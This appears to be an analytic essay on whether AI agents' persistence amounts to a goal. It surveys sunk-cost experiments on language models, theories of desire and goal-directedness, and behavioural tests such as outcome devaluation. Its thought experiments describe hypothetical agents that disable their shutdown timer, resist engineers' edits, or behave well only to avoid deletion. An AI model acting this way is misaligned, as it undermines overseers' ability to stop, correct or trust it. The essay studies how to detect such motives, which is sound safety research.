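The other way to check often is to make each check cheap, as Anthropic's `/goal` command does by using a small second model. But in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026), adding a separate controller raised the cost of agents working in a computer terminal without improving their success. The controller assessed the agent's situation and chose between continuing, investigating, recovering from a repeated failure, and abandoning the task.

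### Three exits

Goal-directed persistence therefore includes its own conditions for stopping. The agent can stop because it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, or because the goal is no longer wanted. None of the definitions mentions the agent keeping itself running.

All three exits depend on what the agent believes, so a false belief can make it stop too early or too late, and an agent that can never be sure its report went through may never use the "achieved" exit. An agent can also stop too early by relying on the wrong kind of belief. Rao and Georgeff discuss the "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent drops its plan because it believes the plan will work. The midnight agent would make this mistake if it assumed the report would be filed because it intended to file it, and so left the work undone.

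A maintenance goal, such as keeping an archive complete, is never finished. Rao and Georgeff's rule against infinite deferral still makes an agent's intention to pursue such a goal end eventually, though they note that a designer could restrict the rule to avoid this. Without the rule, the agent would stop only if the task became impossible or unwanted.

None of these conditions for giving up covers a goal that is possible and wanted but not worth the effort. A fanatically committed agent with a one-in-a-million chance of filing the report has to keep trying, just like an agent trained with a reward for success and no penalty for effort. The relativised version can handle this, but only if someone includes a condition such as "this is worth another hour" in *q*.

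### Do language models hold on to failing plans?

People often continue with a plan because they have already put money or effort into it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and economists call a similar tendency the sunk-cost fallacy. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked people to divide research money between two divisions of a company. They gave a failing division more money if they had chosen it themselves.

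*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated the experiment with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model gave $10 million to one division, learned how that division had done, and then split another $20 million. When the division it had chosen did badly, the model gave that division $4.65 million on average, compared with $5.18 million when a predecessor had made the bad choice. So the model cut funding after failure in both cases, and cut slightly more when the failure was its own, the opposite of what people did. As an adviser, it endorsed none of 500 proposals to reinvest in a failing division.

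Barkett and colleagues did report escalation in two other set-ups. In the first, 99.2% of discussions ended in escalation when two models discussed the decision as equals, compared with 46.2% when one model had the final say. But the published figures for how the models split the money are inconsistent. The average share for one division is given as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but as 0.487 overall, even though the groups are almost the same size. In the second set-up, the model played a vice president who had championed a failing division for over two decades, and it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. However, the character's stock options were tied to the division, which gave him a selfish reason to fund it, and there was no comparison group without the backstory. The result may therefore reflect role-playing more than sunk costs.

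Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model. He tested twelve conditions, varying whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the scenario was familiar or invented, and what personality the prompt gave the model. In nine conditions, mentioning an earlier investment made no difference to how often the model continued. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 in humans. However, the scenarios told the model that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the decision required little judgment.

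Other results are mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game designed to show that people persist with goals they would do better to drop. The study ran each model 40 times and could not rule out that a model that resembled people had seen the published human data in training.

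In all of these tests, a model makes a decision about a story or a game. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested something closer to an agent at work. They built small collections of fictional documents and asked questions such as which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. One trail of documents led to the answer and another was a dead end. Before the agent started, they filled its history with ten searches along the dead end, or with ten equally long searches through unrelated documents. They recorded whether it switched to the productive trail within 12 tool calls.

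With no history, all nine models switched every time. After the dead-end history, eight of them switched less often than after the unrelated history. The switch rate dropped by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven of these, and from 87% to 23.5% for the eighth, Qwen3-Next. The ninth model, MiniMax M2.5, always switched.

This is good evidence that failed work can keep an agent on a bad path, but it doesn't look much like human escalation. In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described the same failed searches either as the agent's own work or as a previous assistant's and found no detectable difference, whereas Staw's subjects escalated when they were responsible for the failure. The agents may just have followed the names and topics already in their context. The prompt also told them to continue from where they had left off, which they could have read as an instruction to keep searching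 in the same direction. And since every question had an answer, the right response was to change methods, not to give up.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) tested the "impossible" exit with Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Some of the puzzles were made too hard for the models. The models tended to keep reasoning even when the prompt encouraged them to admit that they couldn't solve a puzzle. gpt-oss-120B, which showed no sunk-cost effect in Bose's scenarios, failed to give up here even with that encouragement. One plausible reading is that the model can abandon a plan when told it is hopeless but is bad at working that out for itself.

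*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents with tools also frequently continue when they lack a capability that the task requires. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act on one version and hold back on the other. No model got both versions right in more than 60% of pairs, and accuracy was on average 21 percentage points higher on the tasks that called for action. The models held back most reliably when they lacked a capability (61%) and least reliably when the request contradicted itself (33%). Some tasks called for holding back only because information was missing, which isn't the same as giving up.

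Agents also stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) gave them tasks that were complete only when an outside program had confirmed a set number of items, such as files collected from a software repository. Leading agents completed many of the tasks that asked for 50 items but did much worse on those that asked for 100. Each item was of low to medium difficulty, so the goal was probably not impossible. Some agents may have lost count and believed they had finished, while others may have stopped without reaching any of the three exits.

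## Is a bare tendency to keep going a goal?

Cohen and Levesque could write GOAL into a formula. A real system has no such label, so anyone who finds an agent still running has to decide whether its tendency to keep going amounts to a goal. Two kinds of philosophical theory are relevant: theories of desire, which try to explain what it is to want something, and theories of goal-directedness, which try to explain what makes a process aim at an end, whether or not it involves a mind.

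Suppose an agent's stop action is a reply without a tool call, and training has left it unable to produce one. It calls a tool at every step, but its choice of tool has nothing to do with keeping itself running, and it does nothing to prevent its user from closing the program. Does this agent want to keep running?

### Wanting as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. In its simplest form, an organism desires something if it is disposed to act so as to bring that thing about. By this definition, the agent desires to keep going, because each tool call keeps the run open for one more step. But the definition also implies that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter, since she is disposed to act so as to stutter, and that seems an odd conclusion.

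Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that includes beliefs, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Michael Smith has defended this version. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, quote a similar definition from Robert Stalnaker, on which someone desires an outcome if he is disposed to act in ways that would tend to produce it if his beliefs were true.

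If we also consider the agent's beliefs, its tendency to keep going no longer counts as a goal. Imagine that the user changes the harness so that a tool call ends the run and a plain reply continues it, and tells the agent so. An agent that wanted to keep running, and understood the message, would switch to plain replies. This agent calls a tool as usual, and its run ends. Training had made it produce tool calls, which happened to keep it running under the old rules.

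Smith also used dispositions to explain what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. In "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), Smith argued roughly that a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to persist when the person perceives that it is unsatisfied, and to dispose them to satisfy it. If the agent learns that its server will shut down in five minutes, its tendency to call tools persists but doesn't dispose it to do anything about the shutdown, so the tendency meets only the first of Smith's two conditions for a desire.

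Even the version with beliefs may count too many tendencies as desires. Dennis Stampe gives the example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and who gets so nervous that he serves that way, though he doesn't want to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining desires by their function, so a tendency's history matters. Selection favoured the controllers in Shkolnikov's dish that lasted longer, so one could argue that lasting is what their behaviour is for, whereas an agent that lost its stop action through a programming error has no such history of selection.

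### The man who turns on radios

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that makes him try to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn argued that this state gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one. It may explain what causes him to do it, but it doesn't make doing it sensible.

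Smithies and Weiss call this man radioman, and they assume that his beliefs guide his actions. He will enter a room if he thinks it contains radios, but not if he thinks they are rigged with explosives. So radioman chooses means of turning on radios, while the never-stopping agent doesn't choose means at all. If radioman's disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, the never-stopping agent's tendency can hardly give it a reason to keep running.

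Quinn's conclusion was about reasons, and he said he wasn't sure whether radioman's state was a desire. Smithies and Weiss argue that it isn't. They focus on basic desires, the ones a person has for no further reason. In their view, a basic desire by its nature gives the person a reason to act. They also hold that someone has a reason only if it would be rational for him to believe, on reflection, that he has one. When radioman asks himself why he keeps turning on radios, he finds nothing in its favor, because he doesn't enjoy it and it helps nobody. They conclude that he lacks the feeling a basic desire requires. To have a basic desire, a person must feel attracted to a prospect or averse to its opposite, or at least be disposed to feel that way.

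A defender of the dispositional theory can accept that radioman has no reason to turn on radios and still say that he wants to, on the grounds that desires explain actions but don't always justify them. Smith conceded more in 2011, agreeing that radioman lacks something because he wouldn't like the world to be the way he is disposed to make it. Smithies and Weiss think liking is the wrong feeling to focus on, because a person can feel drawn to retirement and then find it boring.

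The first reply seems good enough for predicting behaviour. If a neighbour switches off a radio because it keeps her awake, radioman will look for a way to turn it back on, whatever we call his state. Quinn's case is a strong objection to the idea that a disposition can make an action reasonable, but a weaker one to treating radioman as if he had a goal.

### Goodness and reward

Other theories define desire in terms of goodness. On the simplest, to desire something is to believe that it is good. Stampe and Graham Oddie propose instead that to desire something is for it to appear good, much as a face can look familiar before anyone has judged whose it is. The never-stopping agent does not count as desiring to keep running on either version, because nothing in the case requires it to represent running as good or bad. A language model could write "it is good that I am still running" with or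 without the tendency to keep going.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a puzzle for these theories. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they probably don't represent anything as good. If rats can have desires without representing anything as good, it isn't obvious why people can't, or why a machine would have to meet a higher standard.

Timothy Schroeder argues that the brain's dopamine system is the common cause of the effects people associate with desire, and that its output is a kind of learning signal. In his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. When a model is trained with a reward of +1 per step, a count of steps drives the learning, so a system that included the counter might qualify as desiring to run. But the counter is normally part of the training program, not the model, and the learning stops when training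 does. A finished model with fixed weights could therefore keep running forever without desiring anything, at least in Schroeder's sense.

Many people will find that hard to accept, since the model behaves exactly as it did on the last day of training. Conversely, the theory allows that a creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. Schroeder can reply that science should settle what desire is, even if the result is unfamiliar.

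Some philosophers hold holistic theories of desire, on which a creature desires something if it shows enough of the usual signs, with no single sign being essential. These signs include acting to get the thing, enjoying the thought of it, judging it good and paying attention to reasons for it. The never-stopping agent shows at best a weak form of the first sign.

### Reaching one end by many routes

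A homing torpedo clearly has a target, even though it has no feelings about it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe two features that philosophers have long used to explain this. One is persistence, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. If a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo aside, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone. The other is plasticity, the tendency to find the course from different starting points. The torpedo can find its way to the ship whether it sets out from the south or the west. Richard Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the mark of goal-directedness in 1953, and Ernest Nagel later included both features in his account. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which follows Nagel here, adds that a process can be goal-directed without intentionality, meaning without any mental state about the goal.

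This sense of persistence is narrower than the everyday one. Lee and McShea contrast it with the sense used in research on random walks, where persistence means continuing in the same direction. A bacterium that swims in a straight line away from its food is highly persistent in the random-walk sense but not at all in Lee and McShea's. The never-stopping agent resembles this bacterium. It carries on until something disturbs it, and it does not restart after its user closes the program.

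A re-prompt loop is a slightly better candidate for having a goal, because the model and harness together return to running after one kind of disturbance, the model stopping. But a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom from wherever it starts, and hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to changes in one another. The loop just about has such parts, since the harness responds when the model exits. Lee and McShea treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and a loop with one response to one disturbance would presumably rank low.

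Other writers put more weight on reaching the same end by different means than on reaching it from different starting points. In The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, the biologist E. S. Russell observes that the end state is more constant than the method of reaching it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Cognitive ethology*, turns a similar idea into a rule. Under this rule, an animal has eating as its goal if it reliably does whatever it can that will lead to eating. For example, it kills or climbs when doing so will get it food.

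The rule fails for the never-stopping agent if "still running" replaces "eating". The agent calls tools when calling tools will keep it running, but it wouldn't click a button to extend its session. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* shows why this matters with the example of a chameleon that seems to want a fly when it flicks out its tongue to catch it. If biologists found that a single simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, most people would stop explaining the movement in terms of wants. The never-stopping agent's blocked end marker is at least as simple a mechanism.

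Russell also treats a goal as something that brings activity to an end. A rat that has had enough of a food stops eating it, and the cells around a wound stop repairing it once it has healed. A bare tendency to keep running has no such end point. Maintenance goals don't have one either, but a thermostat still switches the heating off when the house is warm enough.

Nagel's account doesn't handle unreachable goals well. Douglas Ehring pointed out that it requires a system to be able to make the adjustments that would achieve its goal. An agent that had tried four file formats on an archive that will never accept any of them would then not have the goal of filing its report, which seems wrong. Israel Scheffler made a related objection to theories that depend on signals from the target, since people have searched for the Holy Grail without receiving any. Plasticity is still good evidence of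 a goal, but a definition shouldn't require the goal to be reachable.

### The wasp at the burrow

Philosophers often illustrate rigid behaviour with a digger wasp called *Sphex*. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes inside to inspect it, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the edge and inspects the burrow again. In the popular story, she did this forty times and never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour like this, which looks carefully planned but is a fixed routine.

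Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described another colony in which the wasps stopped repeating the routine after a few attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp, which dragged her prey straight in after they had moved it four times. A 1931 book reported both Fabre's result and the Peckhams'. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed that book among his sources but left out the Peckhams' result when he retold the story in 1963, and philosophers relied on his version.

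In the most careful test Keijzer found, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann suggested why a wasp might repeat the visit. Prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, so going in first is probably useful.

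Even a wasp that never breaks the loop is partly flexible. She finds the cricket in each new place and brings it back to the edge of the burrow, though what she does next is always the same. So a loop in an agent's log doesn't show that the agent has no goal. Some steps may serve a goal even when the whole sequence achieves nothing, and a check that looks pointless may guard against a fault the observer hasn't noticed.

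### Goals as predictions

Daniel Dennett, who did much to spread the wasp story, argued that we can predict a chess program's moves from its circuits or its design, but that it is usually easier to assume it wants to win and will choose a good move. He called this approach the intentional stance. In "True Believers" (1981), he argued that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and extensively in this way.

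Anything can be described as having a goal, but the description doesn't always help predict what the thing will do. Dennett considered a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, which everyone already knew. Similarly, saying that the never-stopping agent wants to keep running predicts that its next step will be a tool call, but so does saying that it can't produce the stop action. The goal description also predicts that the agent will extend its session and avoid commands that might crash its server, and those predictions are wrong.

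In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the blogger Scott Alexander described a robot with a camera and a laser. The robot moves forward, scans the scene and fires at anything whose blue value passes a threshold. An observer would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots the hologram on every visit and ignores the projector. It also doesn't resist being fitted with a lens that makes yellow look blue, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

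Alexander considers it overfitting to rescue the prediction by adding exceptions to the robot's supposed goal, such as saying that it minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except holograms. He calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out its program without trying to maximise or minimise anything. If anyone had the goal of destroying blue objects, it was the robot's builders. Similarly, in many re-prompt loops, the developer wants the work finished, but the loop only restarts the model.

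Dennett needn't disagree. His theory makes goals depend on successful prediction, so the failed predictions are a reason to stop treating the robot as a blue-minimiser. The example does show that the range of situations in which we observe the robot matters, since an observer who had never seen it encounter a hologram would have had good grounds to conclude, wrongly, that its goal was to minimise blue.

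In a comment on Alexander's essay, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves in the same way but chooses its actions for their results. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, expects any blue cell it shoots to change colour, and prefers fewer blue cells. This robot has a goal but a very poor understanding of the world, and from the outside such a system can look just like one with no goal. The same doubt applies to the agent with the changed harness, since an agent that wanted to keep running but misread the message would also have ended its own run.

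### How the accounts compare

The table applies each account to the never-stopping agent, assuming that it understands its situation.

| Account | Is running something it wants, or a goal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple disposition to act | Yes | Its tool calls keep it running |
| Disposition guided by beliefs (Stalnaker, Smith) | No | It ignores other ways to keep running |
| Feeling (Smithies and Weiss) | No | Nothing disposes it to feel attracted to running |
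| Apparent goodness (Stampe, Oddie) | No | Running doesn't appear good to it |
| Reward-based learning (Schroeder) | No, once training is over | It no longer learns from reward |
| Persistence and plasticity (Nagel) | No | It doesn't return to running after a disturbance |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | No | The missing stop action predicts its behaviour better |

The bare tendency counts as a desire only on the simplest theory, and the stutter is a good reason to reject that theory. The other theories disagree about what a goal requires. An agent that chose whatever means would keep it running would satisfy Stalnaker, Nagel and Dennett, but Smithies and Weiss would still ask whether it felt anything. On every account, though, a tendency that selects among means is at least as good a candidate for a goal as one that only blocks stopping.

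The midnight agent could show both tendencies in one night. Suppose it tries three file formats until the archive accepts its report at nine o'clock, then lists the contents of the same folder every few seconds until midnight. Its search for a working format can reasonably be called the pursuit of a goal, which is to file the report. It may keep listing the folder for three hours only because it has no stop action.

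## How does a pressure not to stop differ from a terminal value, and how could one tell?

On most accounts, a bare tendency to keep going isn't a goal. An agent with only that tendency may produce the same log as one that values running for its own sake, or one that is still working on its task. Their behaviour differs when somebody changes what continuing achieves.

### Three agents with 100 steps left

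This comparison uses three invented agents, with invented numbers, in the same harness. Each has to file the quarterly report, and each has a timer that will end its run in 100 steps. At every step, an agent either calls a tool or takes the stop action. Utility here means a number for how much an agent values an outcome.

- Agent A has a policy that never picks the stop action. It calls its tools in a fixed routine, whatever they do to the length of its run.
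- Agent B's utility is the number of steps it runs, and later runs count too.
- Agent C's utility is 1 if the report ends up in the archive and 0 otherwise.

B and C choose whatever they expect to bring the most utility. All three have accurate information about their situation, but A does not use it.

Suppose the report is already in the archive. A carries on with its routine, and B carries on because each step adds 1 to its utility. C's utility is 1 whether it stops or not, so even a tiny penalty per step would make it stop. The same happens if filing proves impossible, except that C's utility is then 0 either way.

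Now suppose the harness lets the agent pause. If the agent takes the stop action now, it gives up its remaining 100 steps, but the harness will start it again tomorrow for a run of 1,000. A refuses, because accepting means taking the stop action. B accepts, because 1,000 is more than 100. C chooses the option that gives it the better chance of filing the report. If that chance is 30% in 100 steps and 80% in 1,000, it accepts, but if the archive closes for good at midnight, it refuses.

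One of the tools can disable the timer. A ignores that tool and its run ends on schedule, while B disables the timer. C does so only if it needs more than 100 steps.

Finally, an engineer offers to remove the agent's tendency to carry on. A has no reason to accept or resist. B resists because the edited agent would run for fewer steps. C resists only while the report still depends on its work.

| Situation | A: never picks the stop action | B: values steps | C: values the filed report |
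|---|---|---|---|
| The report is in the archive | Continues | Continues | Has nothing to gain by continuing |
| Filing proves impossible | Continues | Continues | Has nothing to gain by continuing |
| Pausing now brings a run ten times longer | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts if it helps the report |
| A tool can disable the timer | Ignores it | Disables the timer | Disables it if the report needs more time |
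| An engineer offers to remove the tendency | Doesn't resist | Resists | Resists while the report depends on it |

Of these situations, the pause best distinguishes the two agents, because only the agent that values running stops. An observer who took every refusal to stop as evidence that an agent values running would mistake each agent for the other.

If B is impatient, however, it may refuse the offer too. Suppose it discounts later steps by 0.99 for each step of waiting, like the agents trained with a reward of +1 per step. Its last 100 steps are then worth about 63, and a run of 1,000 steps that started at once would be worth about 100. If the pause lasts longer than about 45 steps, the longer run is worth less than the remaining 100 steps, and B refuses just as A does. A refusal therefore helps distinguish A from B only if the offered run is long enough and starts soon enough.

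B also wouldn't resist every edit. Its utility depends on how many steps it runs, not on whether it likes running them, so it would accept an edit that removed this liking if the edited agent would run for longer. That might happen if users trusted a more docile agent with more work.

C is hard to tell apart from B in practice. When the timer threatens the report, both disable it, so anyone who tested them only in that situation would conclude that they had the same goal. C's concern for its own running can be recognized as instrumental only when running stops being useful. The source of an agent's persistence also affects what to do about it. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues that an internal motive calls for some restraint on the system's internal state, whereas an external one calls for changes to its goals, information, available actions and supervision.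 An engineer can fix A by restoring the stop action, and C by giving it a way to finish its report or hand it over. Fixing B requires changing its values, which B will try to avoid.

### Every policy maximises something

Suppose an observer has a complete record of what A would do in every possible situation. It would be natural to say that this record rules out a goal, since A throws away 900 steps by refusing the pause. Strictly, it doesn't. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) sets out a simple construction on which any policy at all maximises some utility function. Let *h* be the history of everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action. Then define

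*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and no agent can score more than that.

The construction needs a small change if the agent can affect when its run ends. A would collect 1 for each tool call in its routine, for a total of 100 before the timer ends the run. If it left the routine for one step to disable the timer, it would lose 1 but could then return to the routine and keep collecting for as long as it ran, so the routine would no longer be the best policy. Making every step after the first departure worth 0 fixes this. A then perfectly maximises a utility function that amounts to "do what A does".

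Shah was arguing against people who inferred that advanced AI would pursue goals in the worrying sense because it would look like a maximiser of expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Coherence arguments are arguments that an agent should choose as if it were maximising this quantity, because otherwise it ends up worse off by its own standards. It might, for instance, pay a penny to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to get the apple back. A highly intelligent system would presumably avoid such mistakes, so it should look like a maximiser.

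Shah accepts that such a system would look like a maximiser but denies that it must therefore have goals. A robot that constantly twitches maximises a utility function of the kind above, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither pursues anything, and there is no particular way to exploit them. He adds that such an agent could even be intelligent, in the sense that it might contain a very accurate model of the world that doesn't influence its actions. Agent A, which knows what the timer does and ignores it, is an example.

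Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that logical implication is too high a standard, because the arguments can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, grants that Shah's argument is sound but thinks it misses that a system's behaviour will also seem goal-directed if it is useful to model the system as a maximiser. This fits the three agents well. The utility function built for A predicts nothing until the observer already knows what A does, whereas "B counts its steps" predicts three different choices about the pause, the timer and the edit.

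Another reply is that developers train agents by rewarding results, which favours policies that produce them over policies that make an agent twitch. This is a good reason to expect agents like C, and Shah wholeheartedly agrees that nobody would build his odder examples. But the reason rests on how people make AI systems, and the consistency of an agent's choices doesn't strengthen it.

Shah's argument implies that an observer trying to tell the three agents apart can't infer a goal from an agent's choices without first deciding which utility functions to allow. If a utility function can depend on any action in any history, everything counts as having a goal. If it can depend only on outcomes, such as how long the run lasted and where the report ended up, A's choices fit only contrived functions, such as one that favors a run of exactly 100 steps.

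### Turning the question into a measurement

Several researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere have proposed formal criteria with a restriction of this kind. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from Dennett's two ways of describing a system, by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals. They call a system a device when they describe it by the output it gives for each input, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each description is, given the system's behaviour. They illustrated this with the path of an object in a small grid world.

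Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the system has ten tools, one of which disables the timer. A device that picks tools without regard to how long it runs has a 10% chance of picking that one. An agent that aims to keep running but sometimes makes mistakes has, say, a 90% chance. An observer who starts with even odds and sees the system disable the timer should favour the agent by 9 to 1. After three such observations in unrelated set-ups, the odds are 729 to 1. Each time the system picks another tool instead, the odds shift by a factor of 9 toward the device.

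This method classifies A as a device and B and C as agents. To separate B from C, the observer has to compare two agent descriptions, "optimises steps" and "optimises the report", in a situation where they predict different behaviour. The answer is based on behaviour alone. It is what Orseau and colleagues call a subjective probability, so it depends on the observer's prior odds and on which descriptions are considered.

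*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal criterion: roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The altered harness from the discussion of desire makes such a change, because a tool call ends the run and a plain reply continues it. B switches to plain replies, and so does C if the report still requires the run to continue. A keeps calling tools, so it isn't an agent by this criterion.

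However, that verdict depends on what one counts as part of the system. Suppose A got its policy from training with a reward of +1 per step. If developers repeated the training in the altered harness, they would get a model that replied in plain text at every step. The training process would adapt to the change, even though the finished A doesn't. A bare pressure not to stop can therefore come from a process that responds to consequences, much as an insect's reflexes come from natural selection.

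MacDermott and colleagues' *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a number, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. The idea is to ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain utility, with some degree of reliability, than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision with *n* options, one can write it as

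MEG = max over β of E[log₂ *p*<sub>β</sub>(*a*)] + log₂ *n*,

where *p*<sub>β</sub>(*a*) is proportional to *e* to the power β times the expected utility of option *a*. E is the average over the choices the system really makes, and β stands for how reliably it goes for the better option. A system that always picks the better of two options scores 1 bit. One that does so 90% of the time scores about 0.53, and one that does so half the time scores 0.

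If the utility is the number of steps run and the only choice is between calling a tool and stopping, A and B both score a full bit, because the hypothesis that they want to run predicts their choices perfectly. If half the tests use the altered harness, where tool calls end the run, B still scores a full bit, but A picks the longer run only half the time and its score drops to 0. C also scores high when running helps the report. A test in which sending the report ends the run can distinguish C from B, because C sends it at once and B puts it off for as long as it can.

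MEG avoids Shah's trivial utility function because a researcher can measure goal-directedness towards a chosen set of variables that leaves out the system's own actions, so "did what A does" isn't a possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues proved that the measure is zero for variables the system can't influence and that rescaling the utility doesn't change it. Their experiments were small and used policies in simple simulated decision problems. They hoped to extend the measure to neural networks by looking for goals defined over a network's hidden states.

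*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from a further problem with language models, which is that an agent may fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability, even though it has the goal. B might leave the timer alone because it never worked out which tool disables the timer, and the observer would then mistake B for A. A system with a hidden goal may also behave well when that serves the goal. If B expected its developers to delete it for touching the timer, it would leave the timer alone so that it could run for longer.

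The study combines behavioural tests with probes, small programs trained to read information out of a model's internal activity. It compares the agent's actions with the best possible ones and examines what the agent represents about its situation. For the three agents, it would be useful to check whether the model represents how many steps it has left. Finding that it does wouldn't be enough, because A also has this information but never acts on it. An experimenter would have to alter the representation, for example to indicate that the timer is about to run out, and see whether the model's choices change.

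### Levers, food and habits

Psychologists faced a version of this problem decades ago with rats. A rat trained to press a lever that delivers food may press it to get the food, or out of a habit triggered by seeing the lever. During ordinary training, the rat behaves the same way in either case.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated them in 1981 with a procedure called outcome devaluation, which *Predictive representations* (2024) and other reviews describe. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less desirable, away from the lever, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes the harsher classical method, which pairs the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. Then the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers anything. The experimenter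 withholds the food because a rat that received it during the test could learn on the spot to stop pressing. Without the food, the rat can hold back only by combining what it knows about the lever with what it now thinks of the food.

A goal-directed rat presses less, while a rat with a habit keeps pressing. Experimenters have found that pressing tends to be goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. Damage to different parts of the brain can also make behaviour more goal-directed or more habitual, which suggests that an animal has both kinds of control and that they compete.

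The companion test is contingency degradation. The experimenter keeps the food as good as ever but delivers it just as often when the rat does nothing as when it presses the lever. A rat that presses in order to get food then has no reason to continue. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine made sensitivity to both changes the standard for calling an action goal-directed. Habits respond slowly to degradation, and more slowly the longer the training has lasted. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reproduced this pattern in a simulated agent with two policies, one that adapts quickly and a default that changes slowly. Training rewards the agent for keeping its behaviour simple to describe, so the default gradually comes to copy the quick policy. The agent adjusts fast if the reward is disconnected from the action early on, but takes much longer to drop the action after long training,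 because the default has absorbed it.

The result of one devaluation test, then, describes an action at a certain point in training and not the animal for life.

### Devaluing an agent's work

An agent that runs because running serves its task should stop when the task loses its point. If it carries on, it may have a habit of running or may value running for its own sake. Devaluing the task can't tell these apart, because it doesn't devalue running itself. Changing which actions keep the agent running can, because an agent that values running will look for the new way to keep running.

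| What keeps the agent running | When running no longer achieves anything else | When tool calls end the run and plain replies extend it |
|---|---|---|
| A habit (A) | Continues | Still calls tools, so its run ends |
| A terminal value on running (B) | Continues | Switches to plain replies |
| A task goal (C) | Has no reason to continue | Switches if the task still needs the run |

In a closer copy of contingency degradation, the harness would keep every run going for 100 steps whatever the agent did. B would then have no reason to prefer either tool calls or plain replies, so its behaviour would be hard to interpret. Reversing the link gives a clearer prediction.

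*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how an experimenter could run a devaluation experiment on a language-model agent that has learned from the consequences of its actions. The experimenter can devalue an outcome silently, by no longer rewarding it during an extra round of training, or openly, by announcing that it has lost its value. The silent method works only on an agent that is still learning. A model with fixed weights could learn of the change only from its context, so the experimenter has to tell most agents in use today about it.

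Telling an agent "this is worthless now" sounds a lot like an instruction to stop, which the agent might obey without weighing any outcome. It would be better to state a fact and let the agent draw the conclusion. Suppose the agent has learned to file reports in an archive and post summaries on a notice board. The experimenter mentions that the archive will delete everything tonight, then lets the agent work while its tools return only a neutral acknowledgement, just as the lever delivers no food in the rat experiment. An agent that files reports to keep them in the archive should stop filing but continue posting. If it also stops posting, it has probably taken the message as a general signal to stop working.

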